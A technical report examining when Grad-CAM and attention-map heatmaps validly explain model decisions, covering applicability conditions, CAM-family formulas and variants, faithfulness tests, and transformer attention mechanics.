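# Attention Maps and Grad-CAM as Explanations: What They Presuppose and Where They Do Not Apply

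## What these heatmaps are and what it means for a method to apply to a model

Attention maps and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) are two widely used ways of showing what an AI model based an output on. Both are attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its share in the model's output, and both usually display the scores as a heatmap, with colours laid over the image or text. Both compute these scores from quantities inside the model. Grad-CAM weights the internal grids of a convolutional neural network by averaged gradients, and an attention map shows the proportions in which a transformer mixes information between parts of its input. Many AI systems have neither these grids nor these proportions, but engineers still produce heatmaps for some of those systems, and readers take them as explanations.

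In an invented but realistic example, a skin clinic's software takes a close-up photograph of a mole, returns the diagnosis "melanoma", and displays the photograph with a red patch over the darkest part of the mole. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, made the diagnosis, while a separate neural network produced the heatmap. A doctor would naturally read the red patch as the reason for the diagnosis, but the forest received a list of numbers rather than a picture, and it has no internal grid to colour in. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* (Alshmrani, Alotaibi and Alfakeeh, 2026) describes a system of this design, tested on public images, whose forest classifies images using 1,280 numbers from a neural network and 96 hand-designed measurements of texture and colour. *Fostering trust and interpretability in skin cancer classification*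 (Roy, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts a random forest behind convolutional layers and uses Grad-CAM to understand the combined model's decisions.

The red patch may well cover something medically important. Whether it had anything to do with the forest's answer depends on how the parts of the system connect, and understanding those connections requires knowing what each kind of model contains.

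### What the models contain

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. In a convolutional neural network, most layers consist of small filters that slide across the image. A filter computes one number at each position, high where the image matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. The grid of these numbers is the filter's feature map. Each filter's place in the layer is called a channel, so a layer with 1,280 filters has 1,280 channels and produces 1,280 feature maps.

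Deeper layers apply their filters to the feature maps of the layers before them, and the grids usually shrink with depth. MobileNetV2, the network in the best-performing system of Alshmrani and colleagues, ends with 1,280 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell lines up with a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value also depends on pixels outside the block. This rough alignment lets someone stretch a 7 by 7 grid back over the image and call the result a map of it.

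The last layers of the network turn the feature maps into one score for each class, such as melanoma or harmless mole. The target score is the output number being explained, usually the score of one class before the network normalises all the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the target score gives, for each cell of a feature map, the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. An ordinary neural network has such gradients throughout, because the usual training procedure relies on them.

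A transformer instead cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer it updates each token's list by mixing in information from the others, and the attention weights are the shares in that mixture. A transformer can combine opposite corners of an image in one step, whereas convolution mixes neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only after many layers. Tokens and tables of attention weights take the place of feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on Grad-CAM and related methods, calls this change "not cosmetic".

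Non-neural systems make their decisions without any of this machinery:

- A decision tree asks a series of questions about single features ("is the border irregularity above 0.4?") and follows the answers down to a leaf, which holds the prediction.
- A random forest trains many such trees, each on a random resampling of the data and with a random choice of features at each question, and combines their votes.
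- Boosted trees are also a collection, but training adds them one after another, each new tree correcting the errors of the sum so far.
- A support vector machine places a boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible margin. In its common kernel form it scores a new case by adding up weighted similarities to certain stored training cases.
- A rule system applies statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", which experts wrote or an algorithm learned.

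*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) sorts these models by how far a person can follow them directly. In its comparison, decision trees and rule learners need no separate explanation, though the paper adds that very large sets of rules are also too hard for a person to follow. Tree ensembles (forests and boosted trees), support vector machines and multi-layer neural networks all need explanation after the fact. For the ensembles and support vector machines, the comparison lists feature relevance scores and simplified versions of the model. It lists visualisation only for neural networks. So the field does not generally expect a picture from a random forest. People in the clinic expect one because the system takes a photograph as input.

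### Where the two methods came from

Attention began as a working part of translation systems. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a neural network for translation, so that the network could weight the source words separately for each word it produced. They could plot the weights as a grid, with source words along one side and translated words along the other, and the bright cells often matched what a bilingual reader would expect. In 2017 a team mostly at Google published the transformer, again with translation as the first task, and made attention the main way information passes between positions. Nobody had to build a separate explanation method, because the model already computed the weights, which were positive, summed to one and were easy to draw.

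Class activation mapping (CAM) came out of computer vision research in 2016. It works on convolutional networks that average each feature map to a single number and then compute class scores as weighted sums of those averages. The weights determine how much each feature map counts towards a class, so summing the full feature maps with the same weights gives a heatmap for that class. Most networks at the time did not have this form, so engineers had to rebuild and retrain them to use CAM.

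Grad-CAM removed that requirement. In *Grad-CAM* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with averaged gradients, which can be computed for any convolutional network without rebuilding it. They reported that the changes CAM needs raised the share of wrong first guesses on VGG-16, a standard image network, from 30.38% to 33.40%, while Grad-CAM left the network unchanged. They also contrasted deep networks with older rule-based and expert systems, which they described as highly interpretable but not very accurate. Grad-CAM was a remedy for the opacity of deep networks, a problem that rule-based systems did not have.

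Grad-CAM spread widely. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) reports Google Scholar citations for thirteen methods in the CAM family as of 18 July 2025. The original CAM paper had 13,409 and Grad-CAM had 31,032. The other eleven methods, nearly all meant as improvements, had about 8,000 in total, led by Grad-CAM++ (3,748) and Score-CAM (1,410). Citations measure attention from other researchers and are little evidence of whether each use was sound. Eshghi and colleagues limited their review to 57 papers that produce, refine or analyse a method, leaving out the many that only include a Grad-CAM picture in a study about something else. It would be hard to produce a comparable figure for attention maps, since most people who cite the founding papers on attention are interested in the mechanism rather than the maps.

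### Three conditions of applicability

A method applies to a model when three conditions hold. This division into three is new to this report. Existing papers state the conditions separately, mostly as remarks about scope.

1. The quantities in the formula exist in the model.
2. The positions of those quantities correspond to known parts of the input.
3. The quantities belong to the system that makes the decision, and they cover what that system uses.

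The easiest condition to check is whether the model has the components the method needs. Selvaraju and colleagues say Grad-CAM applies to "any CNN-based network" (CNN is short for convolutional neural network), and that the target can be any output with a gradient, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. All of these models have convolutional feature maps and a differentiable path from them to the output. A decision tree has no feature maps, and its output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attention map needs attention weights, which neither a decision tree nor a plain convolutional network has.

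The quantities a heatmap displays must also correspond to positions in the input, which is a separate requirement from their existing at all. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, have activations and gradients, so Grad-CAM could be computed there. Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, use the last convolutional layer instead because convolutional features keep spatial information that fully connected layers lose. In a vision transformer, the correspondence is less clear. Each token starts out as one patch of the image, but after several rounds of mixing, its numbers also carry information from other patches. Still, *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that, of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

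The clinic's heatmap fails the remaining condition because the auxiliary network plays no part in the diagnosis, even though it has feature maps and gradients and its grid lines up with the photograph. Alshmrani and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps interpret the network that extracts the features, not the final decision. By contrast, in *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection*, several models vote on whether a lesion is malignant, but all of them are convolutional networks, so each can supply a gradient at its own last convolutional layer. Both systems take in the same kind of photograph and display the same kind of picture, so a user could not tell them apart from the screen.

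Even if the quantities belong to the system that makes the decision, that is not enough if they miss part of what the system uses. Suppose an engineer replaced the clinic's forest with a classifier that has gradients and traced them back to the feature maps. The 96 texture and colour measurements are computed directly from the image by fixed formulas and never pass through the feature maps. If the diagnosis depended on one of them, the heatmap would leave out the deciding evidence. It would still show coloured areas, because a standard display rescales whatever values it receives to fill the colour range.

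Researchers make a related distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. A model-specific method needs particular internal parts of the model; XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Grad-CAM* classes Grad-CAM this way. A model-agnostic method needs only to feed in inputs and record outputs. Belle and Papantonis include here LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model to imitate the original around one case, and KernelSHAP, which divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. They class TreeSHAP, a relative of KernelSHAP, as model-specific because it uses the structure of trees. Some descriptions call Grad-CAM model-agnostic, but they mean only that it runs on many convolutional designs without retraining.

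Model-agnostic methods meet the existence condition almost automatically, but they must still meet the others. If an engineer runs LIME on the clinic's auxiliary network, the result explains that network, not the forest.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A method applies to a model if the model has the quantities the method's formula needs, but the resulting explanation may still be poor. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They object that many authors conflate the two. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. Such an explanation may be worse for the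 judge than none.

A method can apply to a model and still mislead. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) took a network modelled on VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights that carry information from the lower part of its last feature maps to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, 24% of its area, therefore could not affect the output. The network's top five predictions still included the right answer for 87.0% of test photographs, against 90.4% for the same design without the blockage. The network is convolutional, it produces the output by itself, and everything it uses passes through the feature maps, so it meets all three conditions for Grad-CAM to apply.

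They then prepared two sets of 100 images, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part. They measured how much of each heatmap's strength fell in the blocked part, on a scale from 0 to 100. A faithful map would score 0, and a heatmap of one even colour would score about 49. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on one set and 21.6 on the other. Most of the heat was therefore in a part of the image that the network could use, but a reader cannot know which part of the colouring to disregard.

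The fault arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients for each feature map into a single weight and applies it to the whole grid, including cells that the later layers do not use. Draelos and Carin (2020) had pointed this out four years earlier in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed a variant that skips the averaging. The variant scored 0.0 on both sets of images. Their paper had 174 citations by Omae and Takahashi's count.

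The clinic is an example of the opposite case, where a map looks right though the method does not apply. The auxiliary network learned from photographs of the same diseases, so its heatmaps tend to fall on the lesion, and a dermatologist who checks them will often approve. But if the clinic replaced its random forest with a support vector machine, or with a coin toss, the heatmap for a given photograph and diagnosis would stay the same. Because the heatmap does not depend on the forest, it cannot be evidence about how the forest decided. It might still coincide with what the forest relied on, since most of the forest's features come from a similar network, but someone would have to test the forest to show that, because the Grad-CAM formula gives no reason to expect it.

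Expert approval does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. As Jacovi and Goldberg explain, people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so they judge its plausibility instead. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps, and their results would improve, although the colours had no connection with the model's reasoning.

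Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and every test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which matters most for heatmaps, is that some parts of the input count for more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If this holds, a researcher can erase the parts with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. It often holds only roughly. In "not good", for example, neither word has a fixed share in the verdict that a heatmap could show separately. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the assumption. The tests can also disagree from one task or model to the next, which is why *Enhancing Understanding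 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

Some researchers regarded attention as inherently interpretable because the weights are part of the model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim that needs testing like any other, and note that by 2020 several studies had cast doubt on it. More recently, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) lists attention with LIME among early approaches whose explanations are often plausible but unfaithful.

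Even so, it is unreasonable to demand a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will find a counterexample to any method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Applicability is less a matter of degree. Anyone with the design of the clinic's system can establish, before drawing a heatmap, that its forest contains no feature maps. Correspondence of positions is the less clear-cut condition, because a token in a deep transformer gradually loses its tie to its own patch, with no obvious layer at which the tie is gone.

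## What Grad-CAM computes and what it needs

In networks that suit class activation mapping (CAM), the heatmap breaks down the network's last calculation by cell, so it accounts for the class score exactly. Grad-CAM applies a formula of the same form to networks that end differently, and for most of them the heatmap is not guaranteed to account for the score exactly.

### Class activation mapping

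Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the map for networks that average each feature map, a step called global average pooling, and then weight and add the averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, wₖ the weight of that map for the class, and Z the number of cells in the grid. Leaving out a constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the score is

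S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of the sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. The class score is the average of its cells, so each cell contributes its value divided by the number of cells. On a 7 by 7 grid, a cell with the value 9.8 adds 0.2 to the score, and a cell with a negative value lowers it. The program stretches the map to the size of the image to display it.

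To apply CAM, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt three networks. They removed the fully connected layers and some convolutional layers, added a new convolutional layer and the pooling step, and retrained on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top-ranked label was wrong rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's figure to 44.9%.

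Zhou and colleagues removed convolutional layers from GoogLeNet to get a finer grid. The original network also ends in global average pooling, but its last grid is 7 by 7 cells, while the rebuilt network's is 14 by 14. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects. With five guesses per image, the original failed to locate the object in 49.3% of images and the rebuilt network in 43.0%, although the original was the better classifier. They attributed the original's higher error to its coarser grid.

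### Grad-CAM step by step

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers between its last feature maps and its class scores, so it has no single weight wₖ that connects a feature map to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues put an averaged gradient in its place. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the image through the network. Record the feature maps Aₖ of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the target score y.
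2. Work backwards from y to get its gradient at every cell of every feature map, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over the grid. This gives one weight per channel, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, which gives Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j) at each cell.
5. Replace negative results with zero.
6. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values to fill the colour range.

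In a network that already suits CAM, the gradient at every cell of feature map k is wₖ/Z, so the average is also wₖ/Z. The result is the class activation map divided by a constant, which the rescaling removes. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is far less computation than covering patches of the image one at a time and recording how the score changes.

Recording and stretching the feature maps makes sense only if their grid lines up with the image and is fine enough for the evidence in question. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) describes a network that searches radio telescope data for signals from extraterrestrial technology. Such a signal can be a line one or two frequency channels wide, while each cell of the network's last 8 by 8 grid covers 32 channels. The author therefore used an earlier layer with a 16 by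 16 grid, where each cell still covers 16 channels. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers are much worse at distinguishing classes. Because a heatmap doesn't show which layer it came from, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that authors report the layer.

Grad-CAM needs a differentiable path from the feature maps to the score. It also relies on the gradient being a fair guide to how much a feature contributed, which isn't always true. A gradient measures how a small change in a feature would affect the score, so if the score has levelled off, a feature can be essential to it and still have a gradient near zero. Eshghi and colleagues list this among the recurring weaknesses of gradient-based maps. Pathology networks often cut a slide into many small images and pool the results, and the pathology review warns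 that this pooling can weaken or distort the gradients.

Averaging gives each channel a single weight, which assumes that a pattern counts equally towards the class wherever it appears in the image. Global average pooling makes this true by construction. In other networks, the assumption may be roughly true or badly wrong.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose to remove negative values so that the map shows only what supports the class, and their maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, a cell with strong evidence against the class looks the same as one with no evidence either way. *GRALIS* (2026), a theoretical paper on attribution methods, calls the step a visualisation heuristic and points out that Grad-CAM's values do not generally add up to the output, so a cell's value cannot be read as its share of the score.

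Rescaling also discards the overall strength of the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities for the dog's breed and the cat's type fell below one in a quadrillion, yet the Grad-CAM maps for those classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. They count this as robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to locate objects. But it also means that a class can have a vivid heatmap even when the network assigns it almost no probability.

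The original paper limits Grad-CAM to networks built on convolutional layers, including those used for classification, captioning and reinforcement learning. Some later descriptions are broader. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as applicable to "any differentiable network", which drops the requirement for spatial feature maps. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, the strength of any claim about location in a transformer depends on how the engineer turns tokens back into a grid.

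### When the average weight misleads

As an example of gradient averaging, suppose a single channel on a 2 by 2 grid has values 4, 0, 0 and 2, and the gradients at those cells are -1, 1, 1 and 3. The mean gradient is 1.

| Cell | Value | Gradient | Value × mean gradient | Value × own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | -1 | 4 | -4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
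| Bottom right | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Grad-CAM uses the mean gradient, so it marks the top left cell most strongly. If the rest of the network is one fully connected layer with no constant term, the gradients are the layer's weights, and the score is -4 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 2. Setting the top left cell to zero raises the score from 2 to 6, so the cell that Grad-CAM marks most strongly is evidence against the class.

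Draelos and Carin point out that any method that multiplies a whole feature map by one number can only keep or reverse the map's pattern of high and low values. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels. In the example this gives -4, 0, 0 and 6, and removing the negative values leaves only the bottom right cell coloured.

Whether HiResCAM or Grad-CAM is exact depends on how the network ends:

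- If global average pooling and one fully connected layer follow the last feature maps, all gradients within a channel are equal and averaging them changes nothing. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map, and it is exact. Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples.
- If one fully connected layer follows directly, without pooling, HiResCAM is exact. Its cells add up to the class score apart from the constant term. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee.
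- If several fully connected layers follow, as in VGG-16, neither method has a guarantee.

These results hold for maps drawn at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM was promoted as working on networks that CAM cannot handle, but its guarantee covers only networks that CAM can handle. This matters less in practice because many popular networks have the pooling design. In an ordinary ResNet, for example, the objection to averaging does not apply at the last layer. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin advise choosing a network whose design makes the map exact.

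To measure the difference, they modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that each ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. HiResCAM is exact for such networks, so it served as the reference. On a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the exact one ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. They then showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who did not know which method had made each map. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less faithful map often looked more plausible. For sofas, workers picked Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

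Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap is not a valid test of an explanation, because if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and scores badly.

### Heat where the network has no access

Taimeskhanov and colleagues blocked off part of their network's final grid of 14 by 14 cells from the output by setting to zero all the weights leading out of the bottom nine rows. Grad-CAM still coloured part of the blocked region. This is an extreme case of the 2 by 2 example, with gradients of exactly zero in some cells.

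They also proved a result for a much smaller network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer, in which the lower half of the grid is cut off. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value in the blocked half is above zero wherever the image is not black, and their lower bound on it rises with the brightness of the patch. The heat therefore follows activity in the image, whether or not the network uses it. However, the theorem covers only untrained networks and gives an average over random weights. In any one such network, a given cell is as likely to be negative, and so blank, as positive. The experiment on the trained network is better evidence of how Grad-CAM behaves in practice.

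Even if nobody builds a network with a blocked region, several fully connected layers can learn to give some positions much less weight than others, and averaging the gradients would hide that in the same way. With global average pooling, the problem cannot arise at the last convolutional layer, because every cell counts equally.

In this test, HiResCAM put no heat in the blocked part, but it left 61% of the image blank, although only 24% was out of the network's reach. Each cell of the last grid depends on pixels well outside its own block, so pixels below the visible cells still influenced them. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to grid cells, and mapping cells to pixels remains an approximation for every method in the family.

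### What the variants repair

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM often misses some of the objects when an image contains several of the same kind, and often covers only part of a single object. They explain this with an invented example. On a grid of 80 cells, three feature maps respond to different parts of the evidence, which cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, the averaged weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patches fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and takes a weighted sum of the rest, with weights computed from second and third derivatives. In the example, this makes all three patches equally strong.

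Grad-CAM++ requires more of the network than Grad-CAM does, because the score must be smooth enough to differentiate several times. Chattopadhyay and colleagues meet this requirement by passing the score through an exponential function. The method still produces one weight per channel.

Score-CAM does not use gradients. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims everything outside the map's bright areas, and runs the masked image through the network. The resulting class score determines the channel's weight. Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map to zero at a time and records how far the score falls. Both methods work without a differentiable path but still need feature maps and a grid that lines up with the image. They are also slow because they run the network once per channel, or 1,280 times for MobileNetV2's last layer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based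 Explainers* (2025) reports that they typically require hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based methods.

None of these changes can fix the 2 by 2 example, because with a single channel, any positive weight produces a heatmap in the proportions 4, 0, 0 and 2. In Ablation-CAM, for instance, removing the channel lowers the score from 2 to 0, which gives a weight of 1 and exactly the same map as Grad-CAM.

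Eigen-CAM departs furthest from the original idea. It uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main pattern that the feature maps share, and displays that pattern. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this calculation does not use the class at all. For a given image, the map is the same whichever class a user asks about. It would also be the same if an engineer replaced everything after the feature maps with a different classifier, so it shows what the convolutional layers respond to but not how the classifier reaches its decision.

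Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran these methods on their blocked network. The table gives the average heat in the blocked part for their composite photographs and computer-generated images. A faithful map scores 0, and an evenly coloured one scores about 49.

| Method | Where the weights come from | Needs gradients | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient of the channel | Yes | 22.7 | 21.6 |
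| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | Yes | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the masked image | No | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score without the channel | No | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main shared pattern, no class | No | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Each cell's own gradient | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the photographs, so the small gaps between Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM mean little. Eigen-CAM did worse than an evenly coloured map would have, as expected, because the blocked part contained a second animal and Eigen-CAM's calculation could not register the block.

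Another variant, LayerCAM, also gives each cell its own weight, but keeps only the positive gradients. In the 2 by 2 example it colours only the bottom right cell, as HiResCAM does. With many channels the two can differ, because LayerCAM discards negative evidence that could otherwise cancel positive evidence from another channel at the same cell. LayerCAM is mainly meant to show finer detail, which it gets from earlier layers with larger grids.

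### Tests with people and with altered images

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with crowd workers using Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to single pixels. In one study, 43 workers looked at visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and said which of the two each visualisation depicted. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and collected nine answers for each visualisation. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. If workers could choose only between the two categories, guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so Guided Grad-CAM clearly improved accuracy but raised it only modestly above chance.

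In the other study, 54 workers compared the reliability of VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using visualisations of cases in which both networks gave the same correct answer. On a scale from -2 to +2, VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the older method, guided backpropagation. The workers therefore tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable with either method, but somewhat more strongly with Guided Grad-CAM.

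Neither study measured faithfulness or tested the plain Grad-CAM heatmap that most people now use. The difference between plain and Guided Grad-CAM matters because, as Draelos and Carin note, the guided version later failed a randomisation test that the plain version passed.

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM's rank correlation of 0.254 was higher than CAM's 0.208 and guided backpropagation's 0.168, but still weak.

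The Grad-CAM paper's most persuasive evidence is a case in which the heatmaps helped researchers fix a model. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a new test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. They used the heatmaps to form a hypothesis and tested it separately by retraining.

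*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 test images of hands. One measure deletes pixels in order of heat and records how fast the network's confidence falls; a lower score means a better map. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 and Grad-CAM++ 0.110. When only the highlighted region was kept, average confidence dropped by 53.71% with Grad-CAM and by 97.40% with Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper and stayed close to the fingers, but the network was also using the rest of the hand. *AgroVisNet* (2026), using 200 images from a plant disease task, found drops of 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++.

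Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced this confidence-drop measure to show that Grad-CAM++ was better, so the newer results contradict theirs. The measure favours broad maps, since a map that covers more of the picture leaves more of it intact. This bias explains part of the gap, but not the deletion result, which depends only on the order of the pixels.

Rankings also depend on how the test alters the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest methods that explain a particular class, but the ranking changed with what replaced the removed pixels. The two leading methods also scored about the same while producing noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, so a good score does not identify a single correct map.

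In a larger comparison of 17 methods, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) rated Grad-CAM average for faithfulness on two-dimensional images. On three-dimensional scans, its median rank across eleven faithfulness measures was 14th. The paper attributes the CAM family's poor results on these scans to less accurate internal representations and to the stretching of coarse grids, which is harder in three dimensions. The family's rankings also changed more between network designs than those of most other methods.

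Grad-CAM can also produce useless maps when it is computed correctly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied it to a convolutional network that sorts images of silicon wafers into nine classes. Checks confirmed that the gradients were not zero and that the target was the predicted class's score before normalisation. Yet the maps showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever its class. Such maps cannot help an inspector understand why two wafers received different labels.

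## What attention weights show and what they leave out

Attention weights determine how much of each token a transformer layer mixes into another. But a token's effect on the output also depends on what information the layer mixes in, what later layers do with it, and paths through the network that bypass attention.

### From the formula to the map

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula:

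Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each layer multiplies a token's list of numbers by three matrices learned in training, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve to match tokens with each other, and values hold the content that the layer passes on. Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The update of token i runs as follows:

1. Multiply the query of token i by the key of each token j, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives one score per token.
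2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Otherwise long keys could produce very large scores, for which the softmax function in the next step has tiny gradients.
3. Raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. This is the softmax function, and its results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one.
4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results, which gives a weighted average of the kind that kernel regression also computes.

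One such calculation is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their results. For an input of n tokens, each head computes an n-by-n table of weights. An attention map shows one of these tables, a single row of one, or an average over several.

To explain a classification, engineers usually take the row of attention weights for the classification token. Many transformers add this extra token to the input and pass its final values to the classifier. If a vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel patches, the row contains 196 patch weights, which a program arranges in a 14 by 14 grid and stretches over the image.

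Some papers use "attention" for any heatmap. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested CAM, Grad-CAM and three other attribution methods on VGG-16, which has no attention weights. Among 180 people divided into nine groups, those who saw one of these heatmaps were not significantly better at predicting when the network would be right than those who saw no explanation. This is evidence about how useful heatmaps are to people, but not about attention weights.

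### A large weight on a small value

Suppose an attention head updates a token using two others, whose scores are 2.2 and 0. Since e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1, softmax gives them weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. For simplicity, let each value be a single number, 0.1 for the first token and 5 for the second. The first token then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token supplies about 85% of the result, but an attention map would colour the first nine times as strongly.

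In a real model, each value is a list of numbers, or vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of each vector after the layer has transformed and weighted it. In the example, this gives 0.09 and 0.5, which is the right order. However, this measure does not include the target score. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on that score.

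### The argument for attention as explanation

People who read an attention map as an explanation usually leave their reasoning implicit. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Attention weights govern how the model mixes information between tokens.
2. The numbers at a token's position still stand for the word or patch that was there at the start.
3. A token with a larger weight has a larger influence on the output.
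4. So the tokens with the largest weights are the ones the output depends on most.

Attention weights determine the mixing within a single head. But a transformer layer also has a residual connection, which adds a token's old numbers to the result of the attention step, so the token keeps its own content even if its attention weight on itself is zero. A small neural network in each layer then transforms every token's numbers separately, and the attention weights don't show that step.

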